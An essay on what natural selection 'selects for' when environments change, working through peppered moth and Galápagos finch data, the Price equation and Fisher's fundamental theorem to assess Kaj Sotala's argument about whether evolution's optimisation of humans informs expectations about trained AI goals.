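# Selection targets and selection outcomes: what "selected for" means when the environment changes

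## The argument and the terms it needs

The peppered moth, a standard textbook example of natural selection, comes in a light form and a dark form. In England the light form used to be the common one because birds had trouble seeing light wings against clean bark. Then factory soot blackened the trees around some cities, which made dark moths harder to see, and their share of the population rose. When the air became cleaner, the light form took over again. "Selection for dark colour" correctly describes only the middle period. "Selection for fitness" correctly describes all three, but it doesn't distinguish the rise of dark moths from their fall.

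The choice of words matters little for understanding the moths alone, but it matters more when people reason from what evolution selected for to what the resulting creatures should be like, and from there to what artificial intelligence will be like. Kaj Sotala (2023) used the moths to argue, in the LessWrong forum post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target of selection.

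### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable features become more common in a population because they help their bearers survive and reproduce. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the idea to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes: individuals in a population differ; individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments; and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. In one of Darwin's examples, long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more young, which inherit their long legs.

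A trait is a heritable feature that varies within a population, such as wing colour or leg length. The environment is everything outside the trait that affects how well its bearers survive and reproduce, including soot, rainfall, predators and the other members of the population. A plant's seed output, for example, depends on the weather and on how many neighbours crowd it and what kind they are.

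Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring of a type in a given environment. Because the number is an expectation, a well-camouflaged moth that happens to die young was still fit, just as a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. Fitness also depends on the environment, so the fitness of dark moths has no definite value until we specify which wood they live in. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) explains that models in population genetics assign short-term fitness to combinations of genotype and environment, then derive the long-run outcome from those values.

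Whether a type spreads depends on how its fitness compares with that of its rivals. A type that leaves two surviving offspring per individual will increase relative to a rival that leaves one, but decrease relative to a rival that leaves three. Biologists therefore often use relative fitness, which is a type's fitness divided by the population mean. A type with a relative fitness above one becomes a larger share of the population, and a type below one becomes a smaller share, whether the population is growing or shrinking.

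Inclusive genetic fitness also counts a gene's effect on the reproduction of relatives and others who carry it. A gene that leads its bearer to help such carriers can spread even if the bearer has fewer young as a result. A moth's colour has little effect on its relatives' reproduction, so plain fitness is enough for the moth example. Discussions of human evolution usually refer to inclusive fitness because humans put so much effort into helping kin.

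### What Sotala argued, and against whom

Several writers who warn about advanced AI have argued that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, yet humans use contraception and do not make fitness their goal. They conclude that an AI whose developers optimise it for some goal X may likewise fail to pursue X. Sotala replied that the claim about evolution misdescribes what evolution did and that the claim about humans is misleading at best.

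The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A participant in the discussion under *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), a post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, put their version in a phrase: evolution failed to get its selection target inside us. (tailcalled's own complaint was a different one, that humans are a single product of evolution and that arguably more of life consists of bacteria or trees.)

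On the AI side, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights, and training is the process that adjusts them. The policy is the rule, stored in the weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next bit of text. Reward is the number a training process assigns to an action, or to a whole episode of actions, and uses to change the policy. The policy appears to correspond to the moth's colour and reward to fitness, and the value of the analogy depends greatly on how close those correspondences are.

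Sotala's post is informal and runs over several examples. Set out as premises and conclusions, the part that concerns selection comes to this:

1. Natural selection makes a trait more common when, in the environment of the time, the trait helps its bearers survive, reproduce and pass on their genes.
2. Environments change, and a trait that selection favoured in one environment can be a handicap in the next. Thick fur helps in a cold climate and becomes a burden when the climate warms.
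3. Whichever trait selection favours has the highest fitness by definition, whatever the reason for which selection favoured it.
4. So a fitness figure records how strongly selection favoured a trait and leaves out which trait it was. Fitness is the measure, and the targets are the particular traits, which vary over time. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. If selection produces a mind with goals, those goals should correspond to the things selection actually favoured, such as caring about one's offspring, and there is no reason to expect the measure among them.
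6. So the fact that humans do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness is no example of a creature that lost the goal it was selected to have. (From 4 and 5.)

Sotala then applied the argument to AI. The traits that evolution favours keep changing, whereas someone who trains a model to classify pictures keeps the same criterion throughout. He argued that, to the extent that the analogy holds, the model should therefore be *more* likely than humans were to end up doing what its training selected for. He offered this as weak evidence and advised caution about reasoning from analogy in either direction. The argument also rests on claims about human desires and family size that the moth evidence cannot support.

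Premises 1 and 2 are ordinary biology. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which Sotala supported with a thought experiment. In it, a person keeps peppered moths, likes the light ones, and lets mostly those breed. The genes for lightness will then have a higher fitness than the genes for darkness, and one can calculate by how much. But it would be odd to say the owner is optimising the moths for fitness. The owner wants light moths, and the fitness figures measure how strongly the owner's choices favour them. If birds that eat the moths they can see replace the owner, the equations stay the same. Sotala reasoned that if "optimising for fitness" describes the breeder's work poorly, it describes the birds' effect poorly too.

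Half of his claim, that fitness is a measure, has good support. Smith and colleagues review a range of definitions and say that the role of fitness is to quantify what natural selection favours. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that under each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. On that account, this is why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without the word "fitness". The philosophers Mohan Matthen and André Ariew went further in 2002, calling the fitness of population models "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause" in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*.

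None of this quite shows that fitness is *not the target*, because a quantity can be both a measure and a target. A thermometer reading measures temperature, and a person who turns up the heating until it shows twenty degrees is still aiming at twenty degrees. Fitness is clearly a measure, but whether selection steadily pushes towards it is a separate question. Sotala relied on the breeder example to answer that question, and a commenter under his post found a gap in the argument.

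The commenter accepted the equations and agreed that it is odd to say that a breeder optimises for fitness, but argued that the order of causes differs between the two cases. A breeder could pick light or dark at random and then arrange the moths' lives so that the chosen colour does best. In the wild, the environment varies at random and determines which colour survives better and so spreads. If so, the commenter argued, survival and reproduction are closer to what the process optimises than any preference for a colour that keeps changing.

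This objection has force against one part of Sotala's wording, his description of evolution as selecting for traits that are "in an important sense chosen at random". The arrival of factories was random as far as the moths were concerned, but once the soot was on the trees, the advantage of dark wings was not. As he said, the equations are the same for the breeder and the birds, but they don't represent why one colour did better, which is the point in dispute. The objection does not show that fitness names a single direction of change. Sotala also doubted that idea because selection sometimes lowers the mean fitness of a population, when a type succeeds at the expense of its neighbours.

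### Three kinds of description

Sotala and his critic were each pointing at a real fault in the other's preferred words, and the faults are of different kinds.

A trait description identifies what is selected for by a fixed feature, such as "dark colour". It is informative, but it can go out of date when the environment changes. Someone who applies the description from a sooty wood to a clean one will predict more dark moths, find fewer, and notice the mistake.

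A fitness description, such as "surviving and reproducing", refers only to success. It stays true however the environment changes, because whichever moths do best are the ones that survive and reproduce, so it applies equally to opposite changes in the trait. People who use it can move from the true claim that "selection favoured the fitter moths in every period" to the false claim that "selection pushed the moths in one direction in every period" without any fact contradicting their description.

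A hypothetical case from the philosophers Denis Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. A population contains two types of organism. One leaves six offspring in a warm year and four in a cold year, and the other leaves four in a warm year and six in a cold one. Warm and cold years are equally likely. In any single year, selection clearly favours one type. But someone who averaged the offspring numbers over many years would find the two types equal and might conclude that selection had not been at work. This average is a summary statistic, a single number that condenses many cases and drops the information about which trait produced it. Mean fitness and the average reward of a model in training are also summary statistics.

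A third kind of description, a relational one, names a fit between feature and environment. For the moths, the obvious candidate is "matching the bark". Sotala came close to this when he wrote that one could say, more abstractly, that the moths were optimised for a colour that fits their environment. The table compares the three descriptions in two woods where birds hunt moths by sight.

| What selection is said to favour | Sooty wood | Clean wood | What one must add to predict the colour |
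|---|---|---|---|
| Trait description: "dark colour" | True; dark moths spread | False; light moths spread | Nothing |
| Relational description: "matching the bark" | True; dark moths spread | True; light moths spread | The colour of the bark |
| Fitness description: "surviving and reproducing" | True; dark moths spread | True; light moths spread | The colour of the bark, and the fact that birds find moths by sight |

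"Matching the bark" remains true after the change that made "dark colour" false, and unlike "surviving and reproducing", it explains why the favoured colour changed. It holds over a wider range of environments than "dark colour" does, but not over all of them. If the birds left the wood or began to hunt by smell, matching the bark would no longer help a moth, and the relational description would fail just as the trait description did.

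It can also end up meaning the same thing as the fitness description if one words it too loosely. Philosophers have tried to define fitness itself as a good match between an organism's traits and its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this ecological fitness and reports the standard difficulty with it. In Daniel Dennett's version, the fitter organism is the one whose traits better solve the "design problems" it faces in its environment. But nobody can list or count those problems, and something counts as a design problem only because solving it helps the organism leave more descendants. "Fitting the environment" then means little more than "being fit". "Matching the bark" avoids this because anyone can inspect a wing and a tree and check whether they match before counting any offspring.

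The relational description supports Sotala's view that we can describe what selection favoured more specifically than as "fitness". But it also gives his critics a target that stayed the same, since camouflage helped the moths before, during and after the soot. His claim that the target kept changing holds only if the target was colour, so we have to decide whether selection was for colour or camouflage before drawing any conclusion about minds from the moths.

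## How the same fitness figures can come from opposite changes

Fitness figures alone can't show whether selection was for colour or for camouflage, and some can't even show whether dark moths were spreading or dying out. An invented example with round numbers makes it easy to check which figures show the direction of change.

### Two woods

Imagine two woods, each with 1,000 moths, half of them dark and half light. The moths reproduce without mating, and the young always have their parent's colour. In the sooty wood, 60% of dark moths and 40% of light moths survive to breed. In the clean wood, 40% of dark moths and 60% of light moths do. Every survivor leaves two young and then dies. Since the colours differ only in survival, the survival rate can stand in for fitness. (Counting offspring instead would double every rate and leave the ratios between them as they were.)

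In the sooty wood, 300 dark moths and 200 light moths survive, so mean survival is 0.50. They leave 600 dark young and 400 light young, which raises the dark share from 50% to 60%. If conditions stay the same, 360 of those dark moths and 160 of the light ones will survive. That is 520 out of 1,000, so mean survival rises to 0.52. The mean rises because more of the population has the safer colour, although moths of each colour are no safer than before.

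In the clean wood, the two colours' survival rates are swapped. Mean survival again rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but the dark share falls to 40%.

The variance in relative fitness is also the same in both woods. Dividing each survival rate by the mean gives relative fitnesses of 1.2 for the favoured colour and 0.8 for the other. Both are 0.2 away from the mean of 1, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.04.

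| | Sooty wood | Clean wood |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of dark moths | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Survival of light moths | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean survival at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance of relative fitness | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mean survival after one generation | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dark share after one generation | 60% | 40% |

Someone who had only the mean and the variance could not tell which wood they came from, even with more years of data. In both woods, mean survival reaches about 0.54 in the third generation and climbs towards 0.60, while one population becomes almost entirely dark and the other almost entirely light.

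The first two rows of the table are also fitness figures, but they list survival by colour, so they show the direction of change. Sotala's claim that fitness leaves out the favoured trait is therefore right about summary statistics such as the mean and the variance, but too broad for fitness in general.

### The Price equation

The Price equation separates the change that selection causes in a trait from changes that occur between parents and offspring. It takes its name from George Price, who worked on genetics at University College London. In its modern form it is:

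Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The trait value, z, is 1 for a dark moth and 0 for a light one, so its average, z̄, is the dark share of the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation. Relative fitness is w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if dark moths have a higher average w than light ones, and negative if they have a lower one. In the last term, Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value, and E means the average over all the parents.

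Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the equation by subtracting the mean before the change from the mean after it and splitting the difference into two parts. The first part covers changes in how common each type is, with the trait values held fixed. The second covers changes in the trait values themselves, weighted by the new shares. A type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness, and substituting this turns the first part into the covariance. Frank stresses that the equation is only a way of writing down change and requires no assumptions about what the values are, so he can also apply it to the gradient updates that train neural networks.

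The covariance is the average of the product of w and z minus the product of their averages. In the sooty wood, the dark half of the moths have w = 1.2 and z = 1, and the light half have z = 0, so the average product is 0.6. Subtracting 1 × 0.5 gives a covariance of +0.1, which matches the rise in the dark share from 50% to 60%. In the clean wood, the average product is 0.4, so the covariance is −0.1. The second term is zero in both woods because the young always have their parent's colour.

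Suppose instead that a tenth of the dark moths' young in the sooty wood hatched light. There would be 540 dark young rather than 600. The covariance would still be +0.1, but the second term would be −0.06, so the dark share would rise by only four percentage points. Selection would be as strong as before, but imperfect inheritance would undo part of its effect.

The sign of the covariance depends on which trait z represents. If z is 1 for light moths and 0 for dark ones, the sign reverses in each wood. If z is 1 for moths that match the bark, the covariance is +0.1 in both woods. If z is the survival rate itself, it is +0.02 in both. So the equation can describe what happened in terms of dark colour, camouflage or survival, but it provides no basis for preferring one.

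In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) introduced the equation for gene frequencies but pointed out that it also applies outside genetics. For example, if students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who finish, provided the course doesn't change anyone's IQ. Price thought the equation would be more useful for reasoning than for calculation. He suggested that someone with a theory about why deer shed their antlers or why dolphins play picture a graph of reproductive success against the relevant gene and ask whether it would really slope. This only works if they have already specified which trait the graph is about.

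### Fisher's theorem and the change it leaves out

If the trait in the equation is fitness itself, the covariance is that of fitness with itself, which is its variance. A variance can't be negative, so the contribution of selection to mean fitness can't be negative either. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a version of this result in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that the fitness of a species increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness.

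Fisher used "genetic variance" to mean what geneticists now call additive genetic variance, the part of the variation predicted by adding up the average effects of the genes each individual carries. In the invented woods, offspring inherit their parent's fitness whole, so all of the variance counts as additive. The textbook note *Derivation of Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* shows that when generations are separate, like those of the moths, selection raises mean fitness by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. The survival rates lie 0.1 on either side of their mean, so their variance is 0.01. Dividing by 0.50 gives 0.02, which is the rise from 0.50 to 0.52.

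For decades most biologists read the theorem as a claim that mean fitness always increases. This reading seemed to fit the "adaptive landscape" of Fisher's rival Sewall Wright, in which a population climbs toward higher mean fitness. According to Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Wright cited the theorem to support this picture even though Fisher had rejected that use of it.

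Contrary to that reading, mean fitness in the two woods can fall even when selection works exactly as the theorem requires. Suppose someone cleans the sooty wood after one generation, when 60% of the moths are dark. Dark moths now survive at 0.4 and light ones at 0.6, so mean survival is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, down from 0.50 before selection began.

Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, resolved the contradiction by arguing that Fisher had never meant the total change. He divided the change in mean fitness into an effect of natural selection and an effect of changes in the environment, and showed that the theorem is exactly true of the first. Frank and Slatkin write the same division as two differences. The first compares the new population with the old one in the old environment, and the second compares the new population in the new environment with the same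 population in the old one. For the wood that was sooty and is now clean:

−0.02 = (0.52 − 0.50) + (0.48 − 0.52)

Selection added 0.02 and the change of environment took away 0.04.

The first difference is calculated using survival rates from the old, sooty wood, which no longer exists. In Price's account, selection always improves a species for "the conditions that existed an instant earlier", and because conditions keep changing, the improvement "does not necessarily get anywhere". At the sooty wood's survival rates, going from 50% to 60% dark moths raises average survival by 0.02. At the clean wood's rates, the same change lowers it by 0.02, from 0.50 to 0.48. Using the old rates makes sense because selection took place under those conditions, but it means that a gain in fitness this year and a gain next year may be gains in different things.

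Over another generation in the clean wood, 240 of the 600 dark moths and 240 of the 400 light ones survive, which brings the dark share back to 50% and mean survival back to 0.50. Selection has now contributed +0.02 to mean survival twice, for a total of 0.04, although the second round only undid the change made by the first.

Sotala described much the same sequence for the real moths, with mean fitness rising as one colour spread, falling when the pollution changed and then rising again. He also wrote that the theorem assumes the thing selected for stays constant. On Price's reading, the theorem holds without that assumption in every generation, including the one after the clean-up, but it does not show whether successive gains are gains in the same trait. This supports Sotala's conclusion better than his own version did, because what is selected for can change even where the theorem is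 exactly true.

Fisher paid considerable attention to the environmental part. He noted that a species' average growth rate must stay close to zero, since otherwise the species would either die out or overrun the world. If selection keeps pushing fitness up, something else must keep pushing it down, and he called this the deterioration of the environment. His larger model, which includes the theorem, has one term for deterioration and another for crowding. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) describes this model as neglected and extends it.

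Fisher also used "environment" very broadly. It included the climate, other species, and the frequencies of other genes in the population, so selection can itself cause the deterioration and may lower mean fitness.

Price found such a theorem disappointing and called the shifting standard its more serious defect. He wanted a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard. Frank and Slatkin, however, thought the division was useful because it explains cases where selection is strong but nothing seems to happen.

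Their example is clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays. In many populations clutch size varies for genetic reasons, and birds with larger clutches appear to have higher fitness, yet the average clutch doesn't seem to grow. In a model that Cooke and colleagues published in 1990, a bird's clutch size depends on the size of its territory, which depends on how aggressive the bird is compared with the average. Selection makes the next generation more aggressive. These birds would win more land and lay more eggs if they competed against their parents' rivals, but their own rivals are more aggressive too and the amount of land hasn't changed, so the average clutch stays the same. The selection term is positive, and the environmental term cancels it exactly. A biologist who recorded only clutch size would wrongly conclude that nothing had evolved.

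### Sotala's breeder

The breeder in Sotala's example prefers light moths and starts with 100 moths of various colours. One gene that affects colour has two versions, or alleles, and every moth carries two copies of the gene. Of the 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one light and one dark, and 16 have two dark. All the moths with two light alleles look light enough to breed, as do three-quarters of the mixed group (36 moths) and half of those with two dark alleles (8 moths). Other influences on colour may make some moths in this last group paler than this gene alone would.

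Each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each carrying one allele. The light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark allele from 80 to 2,600. Dividing the new number by the old gives fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. The light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

The fitness figures of 45 and 32.5 depend on the assumption that each moth produces 100 eggs or sperm. With ten per moth, they would be 4.5 and 3.25, although the breeder's choices would be the same. Sotala's conclusion that the fitness figures measure how much the breeder favours light moths therefore isn't quite true of 45 and 32.5 as they stand.

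The ratio between the figures does not depend on that assumption. Biologists often set the fitness of the best type to 1 and call another type's shortfall its selection coefficient. Kimbrough (1980) sets out this convention in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*. The dark allele's fitness is 0.72 times the light allele's, so its coefficient is 0.28. In the sooty wood, light moths have 0.67 times the fitness of dark ones, so their coefficient is 0.33, and the invented birds select a little more strongly than Sotala's breeder. In the clean wood the coefficient is also 0.33, but against dark moths. The inference therefore holds for relative fitness. One can compare the strength of selection by a person and by the birds in each wood without knowing what any of them favoured.

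Fisher's theorem also applies to the breeder's moths. At the start, 80% of them are good enough to breed, and in the next generation 83.75% are, which is the rise that the additive genetic variance predicts. If the breeder then came to prefer dark moths and applied the same standards in reverse, only 66.25% would pass. This change in preference would have the same effect on the breeder's moths as cleaner air has on the wild ones.

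Sotala's third premise is that whatever gets selected has the highest fitness by definition. This fits his own calculation, in which he worked out each allele's fitness by counting copies after the breeder had chosen. It doesn't fit fitness as an expected number of offspring. In a sooty wood with only ten moths, chance would sometimes leave more light survivors than dark ones, and the light colour would spread for a generation even though dark moths were fitter. Whether fitness predicts success or is defined by it depends on which meaning of fitness is used, and philosophers of biology have argued about this since the 1970s.

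### Measure or cause

The idea that fitness measures the intensity of selection is much older than Sotala's post. In the 1980 survey of four definitions of fitness discussed earlier, Kimbrough thought it natural that biologists, once they had a theory of selection, would want to measure its intensity. He cited J. B. S. Haldane (1932) and C. C. Li (1955) for the use of fitness as that measure.

The four definitions of fitness are the number of offspring an individual actually leaves, the number it is expected to leave, inclusive fitness, and the probability that a group will still have descendants after a very long time, such as 100 million years. J. M. Thoday, who proposed the last one in 1953, meant it to include survival in future environments, so it comes closer than the others to the fixed standard that Price wanted. A moth population that kept both colours would presumably do better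 on this definition than one that had lost the light form, even while the trees were black. Biologists found the idea interesting but hardly used it, mainly because nobody could estimate the probability.

The main objection to treating fitness only as a measure is that this seems to make the theory of natural selection empty. If dark moths spread because they were fitter, and "fitter" means only that they left more offspring, then the explanation repeats the fact it is meant to explain. Philosophers call this the tautology problem. *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, describes how Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, answered it by defining fitness as a propensity, a tendency to survive and reproduce that an organism has whether or not it succeeds.

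A propensity can still be expressed as a number. In the paper's example, a wildebeest has a 30% chance of having no offspring, 20% of having one, 30% of having two and 20% of having three. Its fitness is its expected number of offspring, 1.4, even though it can't actually have 1.4 calves. On this view, fitness can help explain why a type spreads.

Matthen and Ariew, who denied in 2002 that fitness is a cause, are among the philosophers called statisticalists. One statisticalist argument starts from work by the biologist John Gillespie that seemed to make an organism's fitness depend on the size of its population. That would be strange for a cause, since a vase's fragility doesn't depend on how many other vases there are. *Much Ado About 'N'othing* replies that the dependence comes from the arithmetic of shares. Losing members lowers a small group's share of the whole by more than gaining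 the same number raises it, so irregular reproduction can look like a handicap in small populations even when it has no effect on growth. If the reply is correct, it removes a central argument for statisticalism, though not the only one.

Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "fitness" for several things, which *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012) distinguishes. Suppose a biologist releases 500 dark moths in the sooty wood and 290 survive. The measured fitness is 0.58. The biologist would normally treat this as an estimate of a dark moth's underlying chance of surviving there, which is 0.6. The review accepts that neither measured fitness nor a number in a mathematical model causes evolution, but it argues that differences in the underlying chance can.

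I find no conflict between that causal claim and the part of Sotala's argument that survives the breeding example.

The count of 290 survivors is a measure in his sense, and the chance of 0.6 may well be a cause. But that chance depends on dark wings, soot-darkened bark and birds that hunt by sight, so dark moths no longer have it once the bark is pale again.

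## How often selection reverses in nature

### The rise and fall of the dark moth

Collectors recorded a dark peppered moth in Manchester in 1848, and by 1895 about 98% of the peppered moths there were dark. A single gene determines whether a moth is dark or light. The dark allele is dominant, so a moth with one copy looks as dark as a moth with two. The species has one generation a year, so the dates and percentages are enough to estimate roughly how strong selection was.

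Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, made the first such estimate. He assumed that dark moths made up at most 1% of the Manchester population in 1848 and at least 99% in 1898, 50 generations later. By his equations, a dominant type makes that change when the selection coefficient times the number of generations equals 16.58. Dividing by 50 gives a coefficient of 0.332 against light moths, so dark moths must have survived at least 1.5 times as often as light ones. The coefficient is coincidentally close to the one in the invented sooty wood.

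Haldane also used these numbers to argue against the idea that mutation alone was turning light moths into dark ones. One light moth in five would have had to mutate, and at that rate breeders could not have raised light moths that bred true, but one breeder did so in 1895.

Haldane's coefficient is probably too high, as Cook and Turner (2020) explain in *Fifty per cent and all that*. It depends heavily on the figure of 99%. When 99% of moths are dark, nine in ten of the remaining light alleles are in moths that look dark, and birds cannot tell which moths carry them. The last few percentage points of the rise therefore take either a very long time or very strong selection. If the rise stopped at 95%, weaker selection would have been enough. Cook and Turner think an advantage of 15–30% for dark moths is more plausible than the 50% implied by his coefficient.

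Britain passed clean-air laws in the 1950s, and the dark form began to decline in the late 1960s. The longest record comes from a site on the Wirral peninsula, near Liverpool, where dark moths fell from 94.2% in 1959 to 2.7% in 2002. Cook and Turner give a simple formula that compares the ratio of dark to light moths at the start and the end and spreads the change evenly over the generations. It gives light moths on the Wirral an average advantage of about 16% per generation, and gives dark moths about the same advantage during their rise from 1% to 95% in Manchester. The close match is partly luck, because the formula ignores the hidden light alleles and the light moths that flew in from the countryside, but selection was clearly strong in both directions.

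The dark (melanic) form of the peppered moth declined across industrial England, though not everywhere at once. *The melanic form of the peppered moth, Biston betularia* (Cook, Dennis and Dockery) reports that in the Manchester area it fell from 95% to 13.1% in one district and 4.3% in another. *Melanic moth frequencies in Yorkshire, an old English industrial hot spot* reports a fall from nearly 100% to less than 10%, and the decline began later further east along a line across northern England.

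Selection also differed in strength from place to place. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* cites selection coefficients against dark moths at 26 British sites, ranging from 0.018 to 0.208 with a mean of 0.113. Dark moths declined fastest at the most industrial sites. *Decline of melanism in two British moths* reports no significant change in the coefficients during the decline. In *After carbonaria*, Cook and Shortall (2022) found that the fully dark form had disappeared from the samples of the Rothamsted Insect Survey, a British monitoring programme.

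### Whether birds were responsible

We can't tell from these records why dark moths did better and then worse. In 1896 the entomologist J. W. Tutt suggested that birds overlooked dark moths on sooty bark, but many naturalists doubted that birds ate enough resting moths to matter. Nobody tested the idea until the 1950s. In *Selection Experiments on Industrial Melanism in the Lepidoptera*, Kettlewell (1955) describes releasing 630 marked male moths in a smoke-polluted oak wood near Birmingham. Using lamps and caged females as bait, he recaptured 27.5% of the dark moths and 13.0% of the light ones.

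Several findings count against explanations other than birds for the greater loss of light moths. The lamps and the females caught the two forms in almost the same proportions, so the light moths were probably not less attracted to the traps. Both forms lived about equally long in the laboratory, which suggests that the light moths did not die sooner of other causes. Traps further out did not catch a larger share of light moths, as would have been expected if more of them had wandered off. Kettlewell and his helpers also watched a robin and a hedge sparrow pick moths off the trees, usually the conspicuous ones first.

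In 1955 he ran the experiment in two woods. Near Birmingham he recaptured 52.3% of the dark moths and 25.0% of the light ones. In an unpolluted Dorset wood, where lichen covered the trees, he recaptured 6.3% of the dark moths and 12.5% of the light ones. Dark moths did about twice as well as light ones near Birmingham and half as well in Dorset, so selection for dark colour was limited to certain places as well as certain times.

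These two-to-one ratios are larger than one would expect from the changes in the population. Cook and Turner point out that counts of predation and changes between generations measure different things. A moth that a bird eats on its fourth day may already have bred, and if so, it loses few descendants by dying then.

Kettlewell's method had other weaknesses. He put his moths on tree trunks in daylight, although they normally choose a resting place before dawn and he suspected that most preferred the undersides of boughs. He released them at high densities, and some were laboratory-bred or came from other parts of the country. He admitted that crowding might have sped up the killing, but argued that the comparison between the forms still held. Later researchers often pinned or glued dead moths to trunks, which raised further doubts. In 1998 the biologist Jerry Coyne wrote in *Nature* that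 the moth no longer counted as a well-understood example of natural selection. Four years later the journalist Judith Hooper accused Kettlewell of fraud. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) call the charge groundless in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*.

That paper presents an experiment by Michael Majerus, a Cambridge moth researcher who designed it to answer the criticisms but died before he could publish it. While climbing trees to set it up, he found 135 wild moths at rest. Just over half were on branches and 35% were on trunks, so Kettlewell's choice of trunks had been more natural than critics thought. Hooper had suggested that bats might be the real agents of selection, so Majerus also offered both forms to bats, which ate 211 light moths and 208 dark ones.

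Majerus ran the main experiment in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge, where the air was clean. Each night he put one moth into each of twelve netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches, where the moths could settle where they liked. He removed the sleeves before dawn and checked four hours after sunrise which moths had gone. The density of moths was low, and the mix of forms was close to that of the local population. Over six years he released 4,864 moths. Of the 4,522 light ones, 963 (21%) disappeared, as did 100 (29%) of the 342 dark ones. He saw birds of nine species eat about a quarter of the moths that disappeared.

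Cook and colleagues estimate a selection coefficient of 0.091 per day against dark moths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.028 to 0.157. The interval is wide because so few dark moths were left to release. Over two days, the central estimate gives a disadvantage of about 17%, within the 10–20% per generation implied by the local decline. Bird predation was therefore strong enough to account for the decline. The experiment could not test the earlier rise of dark moths, for which the evidence still comes from Kettlewell and others who worked while the bark was black. Coyne had changed his mind by 2012, when *the peppered moth story is solid* appeared on Why Evolution Is True.

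Until recently, people had judged the moths' camouflage by eye, although birds see ultraviolet light and humans do not. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, photographed 65 museum moths of each form and used a model of bird vision to compare them with bark. They measured the mismatch in "just noticeable differences". At a value near 1, a bird could hardly tell the moth from its background. For lightness, light moths scored 1.8 against lichen and dark moths scored 6.6. Against plain bark, light moths scored 8.6 and dark moths 3.1. Neither form matched plain bark well in colour, so the dark moths' advantage there was only in lightness.

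Walton and Stevens then pinned 500 artificial moths with paper wings and pastry bodies to lichen-covered trees. Estimated survival after 48 hours was 64% for the light moths and 43% for the dark ones. They did not test sooty bark, because nobody knows how much soot to apply or how it settled on the trees.

### Finches in drought and rain

Selection on the moths reversed once in more than a century, but selection on the medium ground finch of Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of less than 40 hectares, reversed within a few years. Peter and Rosemary Grant followed these birds for decades, measuring their beaks and bodies and recording which survived. The finch mainly eats small, soft seeds, as *Every inch a finch* explains, but beak size varies, and a larger beak can crack harder seeds.

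In the drought of 1976–77, small seeds ran short, and finches with larger beaks and bodies survived better. Heavy rain in 1983 made small seeds plentiful, and selection then favoured smaller birds. The review *Fluctuating selection* includes this as a case of reversal. A conclusion drawn from the drought that selection favours large beaks would have been wrong less than ten years later.

The relational description "large beaks in a drought" would have held for longer, but it failed in the drought of 2004–05. By then the large ground finch, a heavier species that feeds on hard seeds, had become common enough to compete for those seeds, and this time the medium ground finches with smaller beaks did better. *The terroir of the finch* attributes the abrupt change in their size to competition between the two species.

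The finches' evolution is also hard to predict. According to *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*, past beak measurements account for only about 14% of the variation in later ones. Biologists understand reasonably well how seeds select for beaks, but they can't forecast the rainfall that affects which seeds are available.

### How many reversals are real

Biologists know the moths and the finches well partly because they changed so strikingly, so these cases are a poor guide to how common reversals are. In 2009 Adam Siepielski and colleagues reviewed 5,519 estimates of selection from wild populations and found that selection often changed sign from year to year. *Fluctuating selection* reports that in most of the populations it compares, the standard deviation of selection over time is larger than its average strength. If the yearly values follow a bell curve, selection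 in such a population goes against its long-run direction in at least one year in six.

Michael Morrissey and Jarrod Hadfield replied in 2012 that much of this variation was sampling error. Suppose that every year a dark moth has a 55% chance of surviving and a light moth has a 45% chance, and a biologist follows 50 of each. In about one year in seven, more light moths than dark moths in the sample will survive by chance. Over ten years, the biologist has about a three-in-four chance of seeing at least one apparent reversal, even though selection never changed.

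Majerus's data contain an apparent reversal in 2006, when 18.7% of light moths and 17.6% of dark ones disappeared. In his other five years, a larger share of dark moths disappeared. But he released only 34 dark moths in 2006 and lost six, so one more death would have restored the usual order. Cook and colleagues found no significant variation in selection between years.

*Fluctuating selection* acknowledges that sampling error is a serious concern for most of its cases, though its estimates for the water flea *Daphnia* hold up after correcting for it. It also warns that biologists who see selection stay the same from year to year may not think this worth emphasising when they publish.

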